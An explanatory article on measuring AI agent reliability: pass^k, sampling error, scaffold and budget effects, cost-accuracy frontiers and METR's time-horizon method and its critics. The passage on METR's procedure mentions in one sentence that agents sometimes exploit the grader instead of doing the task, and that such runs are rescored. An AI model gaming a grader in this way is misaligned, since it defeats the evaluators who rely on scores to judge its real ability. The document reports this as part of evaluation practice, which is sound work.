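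Agents can become more dependable even if their consistency scores stay flat. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time on every task has the same true outcome consistency, 0.64, as one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, but their pass^4 figures are 0.01 percent and 66 percent. As models improve from nearly always failing to sometimes succeeding, their consistency scores should fall. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions because they reliably failed them. The results are good evidence that capable agents still vary from run to run, but pass^k is a better guide to whether they have become more dependable.

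The study is also limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold could give different results. It set temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which may overstate how reliable agents are at the settings that give the best accuracy. It weights the three parts equally, but some users would weight them differently. Someone using an agent to brainstorm, for instance, may not want the same ideas every time.

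### Will better models make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time. They accept that an agent that never fails would need no separate work on reliability, because it would also be perfectly consistent. But they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder.

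Thinkingbox reports that GPT-5.4 had a higher success rate than GPT-6 Astra (65.4 percent versus 58.3 percent) but a much lower pass^20, the chance that 20 runs of the same task all succeed (30.6 percent versus 46.9 percent). GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, was less accurate but more repeatable on those tasks, so neither measure could replace the other.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because a high average limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent succeeds in 99 percent of runs, its pass^4 must be at least 96 percent, however its failures are distributed. But its pass^100 could be as low as 37 percent, which matters because an airline may receive a hundred similar requests in a morning. Accuracy on the original wording also doesn't measure how well the agent does when a customer phrases the request differently.

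### How far off could a score be?

Repeating a run reduces only some of the uncertainty in a benchmark score. The rest comes from the choice of tasks. If an agent passes half of 26 tasks, with one run each, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 26) = 0.098

or almost 10 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 69 percent. This treats the 26 tasks as a random sample of the work that the benchmark represents.

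Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. With M tasks and N runs of each,

standard error = √((V + W/N) / M)

V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is now a task's true success rate, and measures the noise between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only W/N. For the three agents that succeed half the time, 26 tasks give these standard errors:

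| Agent | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 9.8 points | 4.4 points |
| A third always, a third never, a third at even chance | 9.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Half always, half never | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |

Five runs reduce the error most for the erratic agent and not at all for the one that always gets the same result. Adding tasks reduces the error for all three, but halving it takes four times as many tasks. On Thinkingbox, even 10,140 runs per model left a standard error of 2.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 1.6 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.4, 66.5 to 65.4 percent, is smaller than either of those errors.

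If testers only want to know how well the agent does on those particular tasks, V drops out of the calculation, and enough runs can make the error as small as they like. Milletarì and Kundu caution that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Testers can often compare two agents more precisely than they can measure either one, because both attempt the same tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which leaves out the tasks on which the two agents agree. If b is the number of tasks that only the new agent solves in every run, and c is the number that only the old one does, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). With b = 12 and c = 4, the statistic is 64/16 = 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level.

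Rare failures are the hardest to measure. An agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. METR doesn't publish the length of task at which agents succeed 99 percent of the time, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks would also distort the result.

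## How much of a score comes from the model, and how much from its tools and budget?

An agent's score measures its model, scaffold, tools and budget together. In the airline cancellation task, testers can make a successful agent fail without changing its model. The agent took seven actions, so a limit of six would have stopped it before it finished. If the scaffold had dropped old messages to save space, the agent might have refused the refund because it no longer had the information that the customer was ill.

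### What a scaffold can change

The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, sets the format of the model's actions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares the four action loops that come with τ-bench on 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o passed 67 percent of them with ordinary tool calls and 40 percent with ReAct, a loop in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The difference is only four tasks, and each task was tried only once, but ReAct was also the worst loop for both Claude models tested.

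The loop also affects whether an agent revises its work. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI, let an agent keep revising. With Terminus-2, a general scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team, the agent goes straight from planning to execution to completion.

How a scaffold handles memory, retries and checks also affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold never compresses the history or retries a failed tool call. The middle one does both and shortens the tool descriptions. The full one also checks each step, monitors for repeated actions, and can return to an earlier saved state. Every run had a limit of 50 steps.

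| Model | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Giving an agent more tools doesn't always raise its score. Zhang and colleagues also cite the software company Vercel, whose agent's score on a set of tasks rose from 80 to 100 percent after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2.

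### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

In this grid, the variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. Because variance is a squared measure, the typical spread between scaffolds was about 2.8 times as wide as the spread between models. A high ratio was likely because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. The grid is weak evidence that the scaffold changes the ranking of models. A different model comes first in each column, but each figure summarises 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle column is only one run.

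Shi and colleagues got the opposite result with a wider range of models. They ran eight, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, using both Terminus-2 and each model maker's own scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

Both ratios depend on what the testers chose to compare. A better scaffold won't usually make up for a much weaker model, but it can easily outweigh the difference between two leading models, which is the comparison leaderboards highlight most.

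### Elaborate agents and simple retries

By early 2024, several teams had reported very high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Their agents debugged their own code, reflected on mistakes, or searched through alternative solutions. *AI Agents That Matter* compares three of these agents with much simpler strategies, which also use the example tests supplied with each problem:

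- Retry runs the model up to five times, until its code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three elaborate agents. Of those agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Their developers hadn't tested these simple strategies, so they couldn't tell whether reflection and planning had helped or the agents had just had more attempts. Kapoor's team didn't rule out that such techniques help on harder tasks. The simple strategies also relied on HumanEval's example tests, and most office tasks have no equivalent.

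### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of the same team then compared agents on a larger scale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

Researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model generates before acting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this as reduced accuracy in most runs, since the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of just 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all four models date from 2025. The result is a good reason to test more than one setting, but it doesn't show that current models gain nothing from longer reasoning.

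The choice of scaffold greatly affected cost. On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, GPT-5 scored 42 percent for $171 with the SeeAct scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 percent for $1,577 with Browser-Use. Claude models generally did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

Scaffolds designed for a single benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, though they usually cost more. That advantage may not last. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the one designed for the benchmark. According to the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, it scored 77.8 percent with the Claude Code scaffold, or 95.5 percent after the team corrected grading errors by hand.

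### How to read a cost-accuracy frontier

A cost-accuracy chart has cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Three results from Princeton University for AssistantBench, all in the Browser-Use scaffold, show how to read one:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 28.1% | $9.22 |
| o3, medium effort | 38.8% | $15.15 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 35.2% | $41.69 |

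An agent is off the frontier if another is both cheaper and more accurate. GPT-5 is off the frontier because o3 is cheaper and more accurate. Among these three, o4-mini and o3 are on the frontier, and choosing between them depends on whether ten more points of accuracy are worth the extra $6.

The frontier also includes the straight line between o4-mini and o3, because a user can split tasks between them. Sending a random half of the tasks to each would give an expected accuracy of about 33 percent for about $12. An agent that scored 31 percent for $12 would therefore be a poor choice, even though neither model alone is both cheaper and more accurate than that agent.

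The test has only 33 questions, so o3's lead over GPT-5 in accuracy is about one question. The difference in cost is much clearer. The cheapest agent can be on the frontier only because no other agent costs less, so being there doesn't mean an agent is a good choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven of the nine frontiers in the 2025 study, while the most expensive model tested was on only one.

A price change can also move a model on the chart without any change in what the model can do. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80 percent after its release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore drew a second set of charts with tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but only one when they counted dollars. Buyers need the dollar charts, but researchers comparing designs may prefer token counts, which don't depend on current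 prices.

### Scores at different token budgets

Each agent in those charts has one cost and one score, but testers can also raise an agent's budget and measure how its score changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with leading models in several fields and published the results in July 2026 as *More compute, more capability*. The paper reports that agents solved about 8 percent of the institute's short hacking tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro by about 25 percent.

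AISI also estimated time horizons, but for an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. For the best models on the hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The higher limit also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra budget.

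If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. This problem is fairly new in hacking tests. AISI reports that until November 2025, many models stopped improving early, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that testing for dangerous abilities becomes much harder when models keep improving beyond the largest amount of computation they used per task in training.

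More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code. In computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) likewise reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but that more expensive runs on a test of defensive work didn't necessarily do better.

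The score also depends on how the token budget is divided. Fifty million tokens can go to one long run, in which the agent can find and fix its mistakes, or to 20 separate runs of 2.5 million each. If one success in the 20 runs is enough to count the task as solved, the score is a pass@20.

### When two agents swap places

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 programming tasks. Agent A quickly writes and submits a fix. Agent B first reads the whole project and runs its tests, so with a small token budget it often runs out of tokens before submitting anything.

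| Token limit per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 solved | 20 solved |
| 3 million | 48 | 38 |
| 10 million | 50 | 56 |
| 30 million | 50 | 68 |

A leads B by 10 tasks when the limit is 3 million tokens, but B leads by 18 when the limit is 30 million, so each ranking is correct only for its budget.

B's last improvement uses a lot of tokens. At 10 million tokens per task, B has 44 tasks left to solve, and continuing with all of them could use up to 44 × 20 million = 880 million more. This solves 12 more tasks, at up to about 73 million tokens each. At a dollar per million tokens, that is up to about $73 per additional solved task, which is worth paying if the task is a repair that would take an engineer a day, but not if it is correcting a typo.

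Time limits can have the same effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of that gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, which still matters to a user who is waiting. Some smaller models levelled off well below the leaders even with the extra time.

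Extra time can also change what an agent appears to be good at. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that should be suitably difficult for another model. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit increased from 45 minutes to three hours, because it had time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them. With three hours, it did best on a different set of tasks than it had with 45 minutes.

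### One scaffold for all, or each model in its best?

Running every model in the same scaffold rules out different scaffolds as the reason for a difference in scores. Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding scaffold, for comparing models. But a common scaffold can still favour some models over others. On Online Mind2Web, choosing either Browser-Use or SeeAct for every model would have favoured one company's models.

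Running each model in its best scaffold comes closer to testing what a customer can buy. It also suits safety testing, which tries to find out what a determined user could get the model to do. But a company can then raise its score by improving the scaffold rather than the model. If testers try several scaffolds and report only the highest score, that score also partly reflects luck.

Many leaderboards mix the two approaches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Kimi K3 solves 97.5 percent of the tasks using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9 percent using Codex. The gap is within the margin of error, and even a larger one wouldn't show which model was better, because the scaffolds differ.

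Choosing a scaffold for each model may improve scores less than the largest gaps between scaffolds suggest. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. No scaffold was best for every model, and GLM-5.3's full completion rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with one scaffold than with another. But they ran each combination only once per task, so some of that gap may be luck. When they chose a scaffold for each model using some of the tasks and tested the choice on the rest, the full completion rate was only 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than with one scaffold for all models, and average partial scores barely changed.

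Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far a ranking would hold up if testers changed the tasks or the scaffolds. In simplified notation, their formula for ranking models on one benchmark is

reliability = m / (m + t/n + s/k + e/(nk))

for n tasks and k scaffolds. Here m is the variance in the models' general ability, t measures how much their relative strength depends on the task, s measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and e is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks every term in the denominator except m and s/k. If m and s are equal, even an unlimited number of tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Using four scaffolds raises that to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

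Across the benchmarks studied, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks while keeping the same scaffolds would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1.

Someone choosing between finished products can therefore compare each in its own scaffold. Supporting a claim that one model is better than another requires running every model in each of several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two scaffolds. The main obstacle is cost. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on 16 combinations of model and scaffold.

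### What a result must state

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "harness card" with every score, listing the scaffold's settings. Other testers can't repeat the result without these details:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and date | Providers sometimes change a model, or serve a compressed copy, under the same name |
| Scaffold version, prompts and tools | Any of them can change the score |
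| Rules for memory | Harness-Bench lets scaffolds start condensing the history at 200,000 tokens, and each does it differently |
| Reasoning effort, in tokens if known | "High" has no standard meaning |
| Limits on steps, tokens, time and money | The agent may have run out of budget rather than ability |
| Retries and number of runs | One success in five attempts isn't the same as success on the first |
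| Processor and memory | Some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks needed more memory than the test allowed |
| Total cost and date of prices | Prices can fall quickly |
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | Two scores may come from different tests |

Testers should also report how many runs hit a limit and, where they can afford it, scores at several budgets. Running these tests is becoming expensive, as some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough, leaving more of the testing budget for results that are still uncertain.

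Even a complete list of settings can fail to reveal a fault in the scaffold itself. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds gave the agent worked examples taken from the benchmark's own tasks. They had to discard the runs, which they had already paid for.

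## How does success change as tasks get longer?

The airline cancellation took seven actions. If an agent gets each action right 95 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the run, it succeeds in 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent, of runs. On a task with 20 steps, the same agent succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

Agents can recover from many mistakes, though. An agent that opens the Denver booking by accident can simply open the other one. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. Then

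success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes errors in 5 percent of its steps but repairs four in five of them, 1 percent of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and a 20-step task succeeds in 0.99²⁰ = 82 percent of runs.

| Steps that do no lasting damage | 20-step task | 100-step task | 500-step task | Length with a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | 14 steps |
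| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the share in the first column. An agent that gets 99.9 percent of steps right would score barely higher on a test of single steps than one that gets 99 percent right, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

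The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that repairs use none of the agent's budget. In practice, repairs use up some of it, and while an agent can cancel a wrong booking, it can't undo some errors, such as sending the wrong email.

### Do early mistakes make later ones likelier?

Sinha's team tested whether errors are independent, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. On each turn it receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate in later turns, although larger models stayed accurate for much longer.

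To test whether the models' own mistakes were partly responsible, Sinha's team edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was on a later turn, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

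Self-conditioning makes no difference to a run that has already failed, so it matters most when agents can repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent repairs four in five of its mistakes, but self-conditioning doubles its error rate from 5 to 10 percent after the first one, even if that mistake is repaired. The doubling lowers the agent's success rate from 82 to 77 percent on 20-step tasks, and from 37 to 17 percent on 100-step tasks. A scaffold that deleted repaired mistakes from the history might help, but the agent would lose its record of what hadn't worked.

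A long task can also be harder from the start. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which it had to multiply each result by one listed number and add another. Each 24-calculation chain was the first half of a 48-calculation chain. The model attempted 100 chains of each length, eight times each. It got the first 24 calculations right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to 48.

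In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens. The drop was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 calculations was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

The second half of a long chain was also harder than the first. With a constant error rate, the chance of getting 48 calculations right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. Qwen3-8B's success rate on the full 48 was 49.5 points below that prediction. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct 24th result, its error rate fell to about the level of the first half. Splitting a long job may therefore help if someone can verify the result at the split.

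These experiments used artificial tasks, and Zhao's models did all the calculations within one answer. An agent that can run a program or check a database gets feedback that might reveal its mistakes, so the effects may not be the same size for such an agent.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks rarely consist of a known number of equally hard steps. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

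METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They average about five years' relevant experience and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where it can't get a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

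Agents then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. Because some tasks are similar, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which makes nine similar tasks count as three.

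At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 to 1, and at the 80% horizon they are 4 to 1, which gives

log₂(50% horizon) = α / β

log₂(80% horizon) = (α − ln 4) / β

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, METR estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 succeeds 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks (its 80% horizon) and 50 percent of the time on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On the curve through those two points, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so the chance of success would fall from 50 percent to 36 percent on a task twice as long as 2 hours and 17 minutes.

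Before the main test, METR uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix obvious problems. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the grader instead of doing the task, and METR rescores those runs where necessary. It also checks that the agent had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

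The curve describes the results without explaining why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to mathematical programming problems and describes the logistic curve as a convenient form, not a claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

### What a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less. The time horizon also differs from the horizon in reinforcement learning, which counts steps.

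Testers also cannot create a long task by joining short ones. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's daily work.

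### From one hour to 27

When METR published its method in March 2025, the longest time horizon it had measured was about an hour, and the record had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated faster growth. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

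| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changing the tasks. The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, but the enlarged task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

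Growth since 2024 has clearly been faster than the original seven-month trend, but the estimates are too sensitive to the tasks and dates used to show whether it sped up again in 2026. For models released from 2024 onwards, METR's January analysis gave doubling times of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the enlarged set. The November figure is equivalent to about 110 days.

METR describes the trend as exponential because an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise until it became infinite. Growth may eventually level off, but METR argues that fitting an S-shaped curve before any slowdown is visible would be unreliable, because small changes in the data could greatly change the predicted ceiling.

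### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the decline in success with task length might have a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If the hazard is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

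success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 is 44 minutes. METR measured 25. For OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour and 32 minutes, the prediction is 30 minutes and METR measured 20.

For GPT-5, the two curves compare as follows:

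| Task length for a person | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

METR's logistic curve predicts more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than the half-life model does. The difference matters most when high reliability is needed. Extrapolated to a 99 percent success rate, the half-life model gives a task length of about two minutes and the logistic curve gives about 30 seconds, though few tasks are short enough to test either estimate.

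The size of the gap also depends on how the curve is fitted. Zhao's own curve for GPT-5, fitted to METR's original tasks, is steeper and implies an 80% horizon about 0.29 times the 50% horizon, close to Ord's 0.32. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. Because regularisation can lower the 80% horizon by flattening the curve, the mistake may explain part of the gap.

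If the gap is real, one explanation is that the hazard rate, an agent's risk of failing at a given moment if it hasn't failed already, falls during a task. An agent that gets through the first hour may have understood the problem, making it less likely to fail in the second. According to Zhao, Ord adopted this view in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

But tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this alone can produce such a curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task.

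| Task length | Well-suited tasks | Badly suited tasks | Average | Half-life model fitted at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 98% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 6% | 49% | 49% |
| 8 hours | 71% | Almost 0 | 35% | 6% |

The average success rate falls slowly between two and eight hours because the agent has already failed nearly all the tasks it is badly suited to. The agent never becomes more dependable as it works, although someone who saw only the averages might think so.

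Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 percent. This variation also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous, because it can describe a randomly chosen task of a given length or one of typical difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which this choice changes the estimate by about a factor of ten.

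Despite these differences, researchers can use repeated runs to test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult four-hour task. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary time horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

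Zhao's more detailed analysis found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, all five leading models in the original data appeared to have a rising hazard, as did three of five in the enlarged set. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the enlarged set that people had been timed on, the results were inconclusive for all ten leading models.

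Even a clear result would depend on the assumption that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. That assumption failed for Zhao's chains of arithmetic, where the same calculations became harder as part of a longer task. If the same is true of METR's tasks, the hazard could seem to rise even if it was constant within each task. Zhao shows that pass-or-fail results at the end of a task generally can't distinguish a hazard that rises during the task from longer tasks being harder from the start. Testers would also need to record whether each run was still on course at a fixed checkpoint, using long and short tasks that begin in the same way.

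The half-life model is therefore a rough guide to how success falls as tasks get longer, and we can't tell from METR's curve whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

### Clean tasks and messy work

The tasks behind METR's chart are weak evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and knowledge built up over months. Transformer's January 2026 critique, *Against the METR graph*, observes that people often share the chart as a sign that such replacement may be near.

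METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. In its original paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in a later study, it found that they scored substantially lower when graders considered the overall quality of the work rather than automated tests alone. METR defends the trend by pointing to similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons there were very different. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

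Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps of that size are within the range METR expects between fields, and the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements. The more serious challenge to the trend is Naam's report that, between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling time won't describe progress on that kind of work.

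### Too few long tasks

METR estimates that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. The strongest agents therefore have the least certain time horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

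METR has responded by adding harder tasks. The enlarged set has more than twice as many long tasks, which reduced the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The November update added the tasks used for the 27-hour figure, along with others that are hard to score automatically.

More tasks make an estimate more precise, but each new set can also change what METR is measuring. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with human completion time at the same rate once tasks take longer than a day. If 40-hour tasks are only slightly harder for agents than 20-hour ones, a small improvement in ability could double the time horizon.

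### How certain are the human times?

METR fits its curve as if each human time were exact, although a time may come from only a few attempts or an expert's guess. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks. Using only successful attempts can also make tasks look too short. If two people finish in two and three hours and a third gives up after eight, the geometric mean of the successful times is about two and a half hours, which leaves out the third person's eight hours.

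In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

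The doubling time is more stable because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. If people need twice as long as METR estimates, time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2, 4 and 8, which still double at the same rate.

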